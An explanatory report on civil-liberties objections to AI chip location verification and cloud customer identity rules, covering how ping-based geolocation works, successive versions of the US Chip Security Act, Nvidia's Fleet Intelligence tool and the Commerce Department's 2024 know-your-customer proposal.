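# Civil-liberties objections to chip tracking and cloud customer verification for AI

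## AI chips, rented computing power and what governments want to know

Training and running artificial intelligence takes a lot of computing power, most of which comes from a few types of expensive chips. Governments, above all that of the United States, want to know where those chips are and who rents time on them. They could find out through two kinds of measure. Location verification checks that a chip is in the country or place where its owner says it is. Customer verification, also called "know your customer" or KYC, requires companies that rent out computing power to establish and record each customer's identity before serving them, much as banks do. Civil-liberties critics object to both, mainly because a system built to find a few dangerous users could end up being used to watch anyone who uses a computer for any purpose.

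### Chips, data centers and clouds

An AI chip is a processor built to perform the enormous numbers of parallel multiplications and additions that AI models require. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally made for computer graphics. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, sold for about $34,000 at release. Analysts now state the capacity of other hardware in "H100-equivalents".

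A data center is a building, or a cluster of neighboring buildings, that houses such chips and supplies the power and cooling they need. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks a site at New Carlisle, which Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic share, first in November 2026. The site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing power of some 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion to build.

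A cloud provider owns machines in data centers and rents them out over the internet. US rules call the basic form of this business "infrastructure as a service," in which the provider supplies servers and storage and the customer decides what software to run on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of that market in 2024, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). Resellers buy capacity from the large providers and sell it on. Cloud customers range from students to the most advanced AI companies, so a rule about them covers both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

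IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour for one H100. At those prices, renting one chip for a whole weekend to fine-tune a small model (adjust an existing model with some extra training) costs between $72 and $335. A frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable models of its day, takes far more computing time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train its Grok 4 model, at a cost of about $490 million. That is about five million times the weekend user's computing time, and would take a single H100 28,000 years or a hundred thousand of them a little over three months.

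Epoch AI estimated those figures largely from vague public statements by xAI. Grok 4 is the largest training run on public record, but it will not stay at the top for long. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anyone who sets a fixed line between "ordinary" and "frontier" use has to account for that growth.

*Compute* is the field's short word for computing power, and people measure it in three ways that are easy to mix up. They may count chips. They may count the operations that a job takes from start to finish, which for Grok 4 comes to about 5 × 10²⁶ individual multiplications and additions. Or they may rate how fast a chip could work if it ran flat out, and this is the approach of US export law. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures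 for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, is the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, and it calls its measure total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform in a second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and a chip that can work at several bit lengths gets the highest score it can reach. So a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. Under the rule as BIS published it in February 2025, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more meets the performance test for the most tightly controlled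 class. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can also meet the test if it packs enough performance into each square millimeter. TPP measures what the hardware can do, not where the chip is or what anyone does with it.

### Two reasons for wanting to know

An export control is a legal limit on sending particular goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS keep a list of controlled items and require a license to ship them to certain destinations. The Act also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip that a company in Malaysia buys lawfully is still subject to American rules when the company resells it. Since October 2022, the United States has used these powers to keep advanced AI chips from China. It tightened the restrictions in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened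 them later that year.

The first reason governments want visibility is to make these controls work. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The width of that range is part of the supporters' case for visibility. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, complains that the United States makes and exports these chips but then doesn't know where they end up. Dorsey backs the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to verify the location of their most advanced chips.

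A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may be able to rent one in somebody else's data center instead of smuggling one in. Allison and Triolo explain that the controls of 2022 and 2023 left that route open. This is one reason the debate over chips now includes cloud computing.

Governments also want visibility so they can learn early about dangerous AI development or misuse, whichever country the chips are in. Hackers have rented American servers to stage attacks. A hostile government or criminal group could use a powerful model to write malicious code or search networks for weaknesses, and some officials also worry about biological weapons and disinformation. If training such a model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, the rental market looks like a good place to detect the training before it is finished. Partly for this reason, the Commerce Department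 proposed in January 2024 that cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs.

The two aims overlap in the cloud but require different information. An export official needs to know whether a chip has left the place it was licensed for. A shipment of chips sitting in a Shenzhen warehouse is a violation even if nobody has plugged them in. An official worried about a cyberattack needs to know who is using the computing power and roughly what for, and may not care whether the server is in Virginia or Frankfurt. A measure can therefore serve one aim well and be nearly useless for the other, and a government that cites both has not yet specified what information it needs to collect.

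### Four kinds of information

"Knowing who is using AI chips" can mean at least four things. People in the debate often conflate them, which makes modest proposals sound more sweeping than they are and sometimes hides how far other proposals go.

A chip's owner knows where it is, because the owner has to power and repair it. The chipmaker knows its direct buyers but can lose track of the chips after a resale. Dorsey notes that Nvidia offers customers an opt-in service that monitors their chips' location, so the manufacturer already receives some of this information. Large sites are hard to hide, and Epoch AI finds them using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. But outsiders can't see a few hundred chips in an ordinary-looking server room, which may well be where a smuggler keeps them.

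Cloud providers collect names, addresses and other basic details when customers open accounts, and they need some way to get paid. These details don't always identify who is renting the computing power. A provider may not have checked the name it holds, and a shell company can open an account for somebody else. If the customer came through a reseller, the company that owns the machine may have only the reseller's details.

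Providers know how much computing power each customer uses because they bill for it. A record of how many chips a customer used, and for how many hours, also sets an upper limit on the number of operations the customer can have run, since no chip can exceed its rated speed. This is the only kind of information that a government could get through access to billing records, without any new measurement.

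Customers know what they compute, but providers mostly do not in routine business. Allison and Triolo expected that providers would have to build new procedures to find out how customers train models or test them for safety, and would probably depend on the customers' own reports. Observing the work directly, on the chip or on the rented server, is called workload monitoring. It comes closest to reading over someone's shoulder, and it is what most people picture when they hear that the government wants to "monitor compute".

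One of these facts can sometimes be guessed from another. A customer who rents a hundred thousand chips for three months is almost certainly developing AI. But more specific guesses quickly become less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only around a tenth of it went into the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. So even a very large bill does not show that a customer is training a large model. A small bill shows almost nothing, since $100 of computing could be for a thesis on protein folding, a chatbot for a dentist's office or an attempt to crack passwords. A chip's location doesn't show what it is used for either. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington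 think tank, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

These gaps support both sides of the privacy argument. A chip's country or a customer's total hours reveals rather little about anybody, but an official who finds that this information does not answer the question has a continuing reason to ask for identity and content next.

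### Who objects, and to what

Privacy groups worry most about identity records. Today a person can often rent a server with an email address and a payment card. If cloud providers had to verify and store identities, they would hold files on many people who aren't suspected of any wrongdoing. Thieves could steal those files, or officials could search them for unrelated purposes. These groups consider the collection itself harmful, even if nobody misuses the files.

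Open-source developers, who publish software or AI models for anyone to copy and change, can accept a provider knowing their name, but they fear that a duty to report a training run might become a duty to get approval for one. Their work depends on strangers being able to join in without asking, and a volunteer project could not handle an approval process the way a large company with a legal department could.

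Libertarians object to the very existence of a power to see and cut off computing. A computer is a general tool, so an authority with that power can reach whatever people do with computers, including publishing, research and trade. NVIDIA's August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, written for the company's own reasons, lists CT scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles among the products that use its GPUs. Most of these are very different from the data-center chips that the present proposals cover. Libertarians reply that a regulator's choice of threshold determines which chips are covered.

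Other objectors have something to sell or a rival to hold back. Nvidia argues that a built-in means of disabling a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. This is a serious security argument against a remote off-switch, but it does not show that a location check is dangerous. Nvidia's own location service suggests that the company sees a difference when the customer has agreed. American chipmakers also have a commercial motive. CSIS reports that they worry less about the technical cost of such features than about foreign buyers, who may come to see American chips as instruments of American regulation and buy elsewhere.

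Foreign governments make similar arguments. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Beijing was then funding a domestic chip industry that would benefit from distrust of the American product. In France, a group of AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans for cloud customers raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suspect that Mistral AI, a French developer with good access to Macron, influenced the warning. But they also think other allies share the concern, and they recall how badly Europe reacted to the American surveillance that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013.

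The objectors' interests and sincerity don't settle whether their objections are right. If a location check creates a security vulnerability, it does so whether a privacy group, Nvidia or the Chinese government points it out. An objector's interests are a good reason to check their factual claims, and the same applies to officials who would gain new powers and companies that hope to sell the verification technology.

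## What chip location checks reveal, and whether they weaken the chip

Whether a location check exposes anyone or opens a security hole depends on how the check works. Under the American proposals, an inspector could visit a data center and count its chips, or the owner could sign a statement that all the chips are still there. Most of the debate is about a remote method, in which a server sends the chip a message and calculates the chip's maximum distance from how long the reply takes.

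### How a ping limits the distance

A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see whether it answers and how quickly. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed timing such messages to check where exported AI chips are. The method needs "landmarks", which are servers at known places that the verifier trusts. A check on one chip goes like this:

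1. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature. A valid one shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and the fresh random number rules out a recording of an old reply.
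4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The signal has to travel out and back, so only half of the delay counts:

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers away. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia, the check rules out China, because the nearest part of China is almost 1,900 kilometers away. The chip could still be outside Malaysia, in Singapore or on Sumatra.

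The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 kilometers, because cables don't run in straight lines and the network equipment and signing take time. If the equipment and signing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the true limit would be 600 kilometers. A verifier who can't measure those delays has to count them as distance, so a bad connection makes a chip look farther away, never nearer. Radio signals travel faster through air, at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would use that speed and get a limit of 1,500 kilometers, which still rules out China.

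A slow reply proves much less. Even if the chip is next door to the landmark, a congested network could produce a round trip of 40 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometers, an area that includes most of China. The verifier can repeat the ping and keep the fastest result, but if every reply is slow, the check has only failed to confirm that the chip is somewhere permitted. Showing that the chip had gone to Shenzhen would require a quick reply to a nearby landmark, such as one in Hong Kong.

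The precision a verifier needs also depends on the location. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive the chip's reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China. Around Kuala Lumpur, a reply within almost 19 milliseconds would be enough.

Satellite positioning would be far more exact, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through data-center walls, and that a smuggler could feed a receiver false ones. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that delay is harder to fake because nobody can make a reply travel faster than light. Anyone trying to cheat has to attack the signature instead, either by extracting the secret key from the chip or by tampering with the software that uses it, so the check depends on how well the chip protects its key.

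### What the verifier finds out

One successful ping shows that a particular chip was online and somewhere inside a circle at that moment. If the circle has a radius of 1,000 kilometers, it covers about three million square kilometers. Repeated pings would also show roughly when the chip was online and whether it had moved a long distance.

The ping does not show the verifier who is using or renting the chip, what data they have loaded or what they are computing. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, notes that the method does not give the chip's exact position or expose the data it processes.

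Two other sources of information could make the result more revealing. One is the network address attached to any reply that crosses the internet. Unlike the delay, the address often identifies the company or even the building, and an export official who only wants to rule out China doesn't need to keep it. The other is the list that connects each chip to an owner. A verifier can't tell that a chip is in the wrong country without a record of the right one, and IAPS recommends combining the pings with a central chip registry. The names come from the registry, so how much a government learns about people depends mostly on what it records there. Since most owners of data-center chips are companies, a registry of owners is a fairly mild intrusion on individuals. A registry that also recorded who rents each chip would be much more intrusive, even with the same ping.

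### Whether the checks would work and what they would cost

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Tracking AI Chips*, a comparison of the available methods by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They assessed whether an outsider could verify each method's results, how accurate and secure the method was, and whether officials could repeat it. They preferred a centralized ping system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. In their comparison, pings were more robust than other remote ways of locating a chip, inventory software, mail-in inspections and video inspections. Pings also become cheaper than site visits as the number of chips grows.

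The CSET researchers expect such a system to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, and they call its own cost "feasible but non-trivial". But they also find significant shortcomings that limit its net value, and they think the debate has paid too little attention to them. IAPS was more favorable two years earlier, when it thought a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

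A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, was higher. It assumed 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips worked with servers rented from Google, so landmarks might cost less. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 370 H100s at their release price. Inspectors and staff to handle failed checks would cost extra.

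Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale". Chips sit inside devices inside servers, often with several companies between the manufacturer and the user, and interpreting their locations would take vast infrastructure and reliable cooperation between countries. This is a fair objection to tracking every chip continuously, but occasionally testing whether a chip could be in China requires much less. Intermediaries would still be a problem, which is why CSET wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers.

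Centralizing responsibility for location records has mixed effects on privacy. It keeps the records more current, so innocent owners face fewer false alarms, but it also gives one organization a complete record of where the chips are.

### Nvidia's own tracking tool

Nvidia already does part of this work with Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025 so that customers could verify the identity and location of their chips, including for BIS audits. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that Nvidia would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

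A hundred thousand chips is about half a percent of the roughly 20 million that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. The change in principle matters more than the number of chips. Customers could previously choose whether to use Fleet Intelligence, but foreign neoclouds will now have to accept it to do business with Nvidia.

Nvidia's announcement mentions identity and location but doesn't list the tool's telemetry, the readings that machines report about themselves. That list would matter to a neocloud's customers. Fleet-monitoring software commonly collects temperatures, errors, power draw and chip usage, which operators need to keep a data center healthy. These readings contain none of a customer's files, but someone could use several weeks of power and usage figures to guess whether a group of chips is training a model or answering the public's questions. That would be a small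 step from location checking toward workload monitoring.

The arrangement also depends on a private company's terms of business, and no legislature set its limits. The clauses in Congress's bills that restrain the Commerce Department would not apply to Nvidia.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. The official record lists three other Republicans and four Democrats as sponsors, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill in the Senate. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location verification. The bill has since changed a good deal, and several public descriptions of it fit one version but not another.

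The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Huizenga introduced it, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. License holders would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. Commerce would then have a year for a required study of additional mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips.

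This confirms what critics of the 2025 bill said about it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes the second item as slowing a chip down or building in a kill switch, a means of disabling it remotely. That is a natural reading, though the bill did not use the term "kill switch". If Commerce had judged any of the mechanisms appropriate after studying them, it would have had to require them within two years. It could have chosen them to serve any national security or foreign policy aim the Secretary of Commerce considered appropriate, a very wide purpose for a bill about smuggling.

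A July 2025 draft added a list of acceptable methods and a clause about kill switches, and extended the main deadline to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill on March 26, 2026. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited technical help from the administration and feedback from industry. Chairman Brian Mast justified the bill by saying the country needs confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military.

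Rehman (2026), a blogger who wants a stricter bill, reviews the committee's version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Commerce would have a year to put the first mechanisms in place. On-site audits became one of about four acceptable methods, and Commerce would decide which to use. After its later study, Commerce "may" demand improved mechanisms, where the original bill had "shall".

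Huizenga offered much the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is softer than the committee's version in at least two places. The committee wanted mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", while the amendment limits them to what is consistent with Commerce's recommendations. The committee also required the final rule to include a duty to report failed checks, but under the amendment the rule "may include" one.

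| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on covered chips before export | A mechanism that can verify whether exported chips have gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms that verify location | Site audits, attestations by trusted companies, pings, or other methods that satisfy Commerce |
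| Later study | Must cover workload checks and modifying illicitly acquired chips | Must cover anti-tampering methods and anything else Commerce finds appropriate against "unauthorized use" |
| After the study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | No clause | The amendment does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Chips covered | Listed export-control classes | Similar classes, limited to products for data centers |
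| Record of each chip's location and end user | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |

The amendment's requirements would apply to a chip only once somebody exports it or transfers it abroad, and a separate clause specifies that nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to regulate chips inside the United States. The amendment also exempts products that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, including the game consoles on Nvidia's list. Its foreign reach is flexible, however, because a "destination of concern" means any country under an American arms embargo, plus any other country the Secretary chooses.

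### Whether the bill bans kill switches and workload monitoring

Supporters claim more than the bill's text says. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by a nonprofit that campaigns for it, answers the charge of backdoors, kill switches and spyware by saying that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". That claim rests on a rule of construction, a provision that guides courts in reading the rest of a law. In the June 2026 amendment, the rule begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", and the list that follows includes requiring a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing means making a chip stop working outside a permitted area.

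The clause establishes that Congress is not ordering the Secretary to require kill switches, but it does not forbid the Secretary to require them. A ban would read "the Secretary may not require". Defenders of the bill can answer that Congress would hardly have singled out kill switches if it meant to leave the option open, and a court might agree. But on the wording alone, the critics have the stronger argument. The same list also preserves every other enforcement power Commerce has, and another part of the amendment lets the Secretary order "enhanced" mechanisms later.

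The amendment does not use the word "backdoor". Its closest wording, in the same clause, refers to mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of the chip. The July 2025 draft did not include "meaningfully", so the protection is now slightly weaker.

The amendment also doesn't ban workload monitoring. It no longer names workload checks among the things Commerce must study, a real change from May 2025, but it keeps an open category for any method Commerce considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". The first assessment must also look for mechanisms that can show whether somebody has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. A ping can help detect diversion, but it can't show who is logging in from another country to a properly installed chip. An official who took "accessed" seriously would have to collect information about users. The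 only privacy instruction for the enhanced mechanisms is that the Secretary must "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk", which leaves the Secretary to decide how much risk is tolerable.

Commerce could also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user. The Center for AI Safety emphasizes that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. That may well be the daily routine, but the amendment also lets the Secretary verify ownership and location directly, "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply information for the record. Rehman, who supports the bill, wanted the record to be compulsory, and when the bill had not yet become law he was already proposing a further use for the data, which was to help verify a future international AI treaty.

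### The bill's progress

Members of Congress often attach unrelated bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets American military policy each year, because it always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report posted by Senator Jim Banks's office, listed the Chip Security Act among three chip bills that senators planned to attach to their version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

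Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last holdout. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reported on December 3 that he had signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time. A day later, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three such bills and that the final text could appear within days. In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act looked likely to pass as part of the defense act but was not yet law. The details above could still change, and changing even one verb in the kill-switch clause would matter a great deal.

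### The case that any mandated mechanism weakens the chip

Critics also object that location checks could make chips less secure, even if no one abuses the data. A chip that must answer outside messages needs code to receive them and a key to sign the replies. Code has bugs, and if a law puts the same code on every exported chip, an attacker who finds one bug can try it everywhere, including in the data centers of banks, hospitals and allied governments. The owners can't remove the feature, because the law requires it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned on these grounds that the bill's "chip security mechanisms" could create new vulnerabilities.

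Every version of the bill orders Commerce to examine "the potential for the introduction of new vulnerabilities". In the May 2025 bill, that study covered only the later mechanisms, and the location check had to be ready in 180 days without one. The June 2026 amendment is more careful because Commerce must first consult security and privacy experts and report to Congress on which mechanisms it recommends.

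Opponents often cite the Clipper chip, as Nvidia did in its August 2025 statement against backdoors. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that secure telephones use an encryption chip designed by the National Security Agency. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could combine the halves and decrypt a suspect's calls. Each call would carry data identifying the chip, so officials would know which key to fetch.

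In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the system. The receiving phone used a 16-bit checksum to verify the identifying block, so a random forgery had one chance in 65,536 of passing, and a computer could keep trying until one did. A caller could then use the strong encryption while preventing the police from decrypting the call. Few people bought the phones, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

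Clipper shows that a mandated feature can fail technically and commercially even with the National Security Agency behind it. It is weaker evidence that a location check would endanger a chip's owner. The flaw Blaze found let users escape surveillance. The equivalent here would be a smuggler faking a chip's location, which would hurt export controls but leave honest owners no worse off. The government's store of keys did threaten honest users, because anyone who stole it could have listened to their calls. That fear was reasonable, since the Salt Typhoon hackers later got into the wiretap systems that American law requires of phone companies. But a ping system needs no such store, provided that each signing key stays inside its chip.

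### Whether buyers would trust a tracked chip

A chip can lose customers even if it has no flaw. No American law yet required a location check when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, but Transformer reports that the proposed tracking legislation appears to have added to China's concerns. Nvidia replied with its August statement against kill switches and backdoors, though Transformer points out that delay-based tracking needs neither.

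This episode supports the claim about trust better than the claim about security. No one has publicly shown that Beijing found a security flaw in the chip, but a proposal in Congress was enough to put Nvidia on the defensive in a major market. That lends some weight to the chipmakers' fear of losing foreign buyers, who could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. When Transformer described this risk, however, it judged Huawei still far behind in quality and scale, so for a while most buyers would have had a strong reason to accept the tracking.

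The industry's other complaints now look weaker. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026 the SIA described them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted quite differently in private. He recalled their answer as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells the interview. Nvidia never put that in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the quotation, but Fleet Intelligence makes his account easy to believe.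 Nvidia will also require foreign customers to report their chips' locations, so it can't plausibly argue that location reporting is in itself a backdoor.

### A location report, a decryption key and an off switch

Defenders of location checks reply that people use the word "backdoor" for very different powers. A decryption key lets its holder read what someone else has written, and an off switch lets its holder stop someone else's machine. A location report lets its holder learn something about where a chip is, and it is "read-only" in the sense that receiving it changes nothing on the chip.

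An intruder who took over a landmark server would get chip identities, delay measurements and perhaps network addresses. The intruder could also falsify results so that an honest company's chips seemed to have disappeared, prompting an inspection. These are real harms, but the intruder could not use the landmark to read a customer's model or shut down a hospital's servers. Someone with a stolen off-switch credential could easily shut down those servers.

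The central record is a better target. A list of the location and end user of every advanced chip that America has exported would interest any foreign intelligence service, since it would show how much computing power each company and ally had, and where to find it. Making the checks read-only does not address this danger, because a spy would only need to read the record. The remedy is to collect less data, such as the country instead of the address, or a pass or fail result instead of the measured delay.

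The defense is harder to make for firmware updates, which is how chips already in use would get the location check. Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip's basic functions, and manufacturers can change it after a sale. Transformer quotes James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, who concludes from Nvidia's documentation that the processors already contain the necessary key. They would need new software, and IAPS thinks a rollout could take as little as six months.

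If an update can add a location report, another update can change what the chip reports or what it does afterwards. A chip with a location check measures the delay and reports it. A geofenced chip could use the same measurement with one added instruction, to stop work when the reply is late. So "read-only" describes one version of the software, and the hardware doesn't guarantee that the next version will be read-only too.

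A location-check mandate would change who can refuse firmware updates, but it would not make the check a backdoor, because the update channel already exists. Nvidia could send out firmware before anyone proposed the Chip Security Act, and an attacker who stole its signing credentials could already do great damage. Today a cautious data center can delay, test or decline an update. If the chip needs current firmware to pass its location check, declining starts to look like smuggling. A government that wanted a new function on the chips could then add it through updates that customers were already obliged to accept. Owners could protect themselves in part by insisting on published code and on separate updates for the location feature, so that they could see what each update changes.

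How much of this an owner has to accept depends on which methods Commerce allows. The bill's supporters suggest periodic audits for air-gapped data centers, which have no outside connection and so could not answer a ping. A company might reasonably prefer the ping, because an audit, though it adds no code to the chip, brings in a stranger who may see far more than a landmark server could. Rehman says the inspector would also have to come at random or at very short notice, because an owner with something to hide could otherwise move it before the visit.

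## What cloud customer verification collects

A ping can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is renting it. To find that out, governments have proposed or imposed rules for cloud providers that vary widely in scope. A broad scheme requires a provider to check the name and address of anyone who rents a server, including a student who pays a few dollars a month, while a narrow one covers only the few customers who rent enough chips to train a very large model.

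### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed the broadest American scheme so far for verifying cloud customers, in a notice whose title begins *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first on January 19, 2021, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a concern about foreigners training powerful models on American machines.

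The proposal applied to American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS). It defined IaaS to include nearly any product that gives customers processing, storage, networking or other basic computing resources on which they can run software of their choice. The definition covered free trials and virtual private servers, which are slices of a physical machine that hobbyists rent to host a website or a game. Commerce also intended to include proxy services, which relay a user's internet traffic, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors.

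None of these products needs an AI chip, and the definition had no minimum size or price. Concern about hacking explains that breadth, because many attacks require only a cheap server, which couldn't train a frontier model. Much of the privacy dispute over "AI" customer verification is therefore about a rule that Commerce designed largely to address hacking.

Each provider would have to write and run a "customer identification program". For every foreign customer it would record at least:

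- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses (network addresses) from which the customer used or managed the account, with the date and time of each access

The program would also cover foreign beneficial owners. The proposal defined a beneficial owner as anyone who owns or controls at least a quarter of the customer or otherwise has substantial control over it. Providers could verify identities with documents or by other means, depending on the risk. They would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

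A provider collects a customer's name and address once, but it adds access records for as long as the account is open. After a few years, these records form a history of when a person worked and roughly from where. Investigators want them because they can use them to match the IP address and time of an attack to an account. Many providers already log some of this information for their own security. The Commerce Department's proposal would require them to keep it longer and link it to a verified name.

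The provider would keep the customer files and send Commerce a yearly certification describing its program. American providers would have to police their foreign resellers, and Commerce could ask to see the resellers' programs. A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran an approved program to detect and deter abuse of its servers. That option might have suited a company that preferred detecting abuse to checking identities, although detecting abuse can involve monitoring what customers do.

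### Why a rule about foreigners reaches Americans

The identity program applied only to foreign customers and owners, but a provider has to ask every customer to find out who is foreign. A new account begins with a name, an email address and a payment card, and a hacker abroad who has stolen a Texan's card may look just like a student in Texas. An IP address in Dallas proves little, because the hacker could be connecting through a rented server there.

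The Commerce Department's proposal would have made providers verify the identity of foreign customers, but not of Americans. How much it intruded on Americans would have depended on what a provider accepted as evidence that a customer was American. A relaxed provider might have let customers tick a box. But foreign hackers could tick it too, and a provider that faced penalties for letting them through would have had good reason to ask every customer for proof of identity.

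Companies make it even harder to sort American customers from foreign ones. If a French engineer owns 30 percent of a Delaware startup, the startup is American but has a foreign beneficial owner, whom the provider would have to identify. The provider could learn about the engineer only by asking the startup who owns it, so it would have to ask every other American company too.

### Reports on large training runs

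Section 7.308 of the proposal would require a provider to report to Commerce within 15 days of learning about a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and finish dates, the type of chip, and the customer's security practices. Unlike the identity program, which left files with the provider unless someone requested them, section 7.308 would send information about a customer's work to the government automatically. Critics dispute whether the law allows that.

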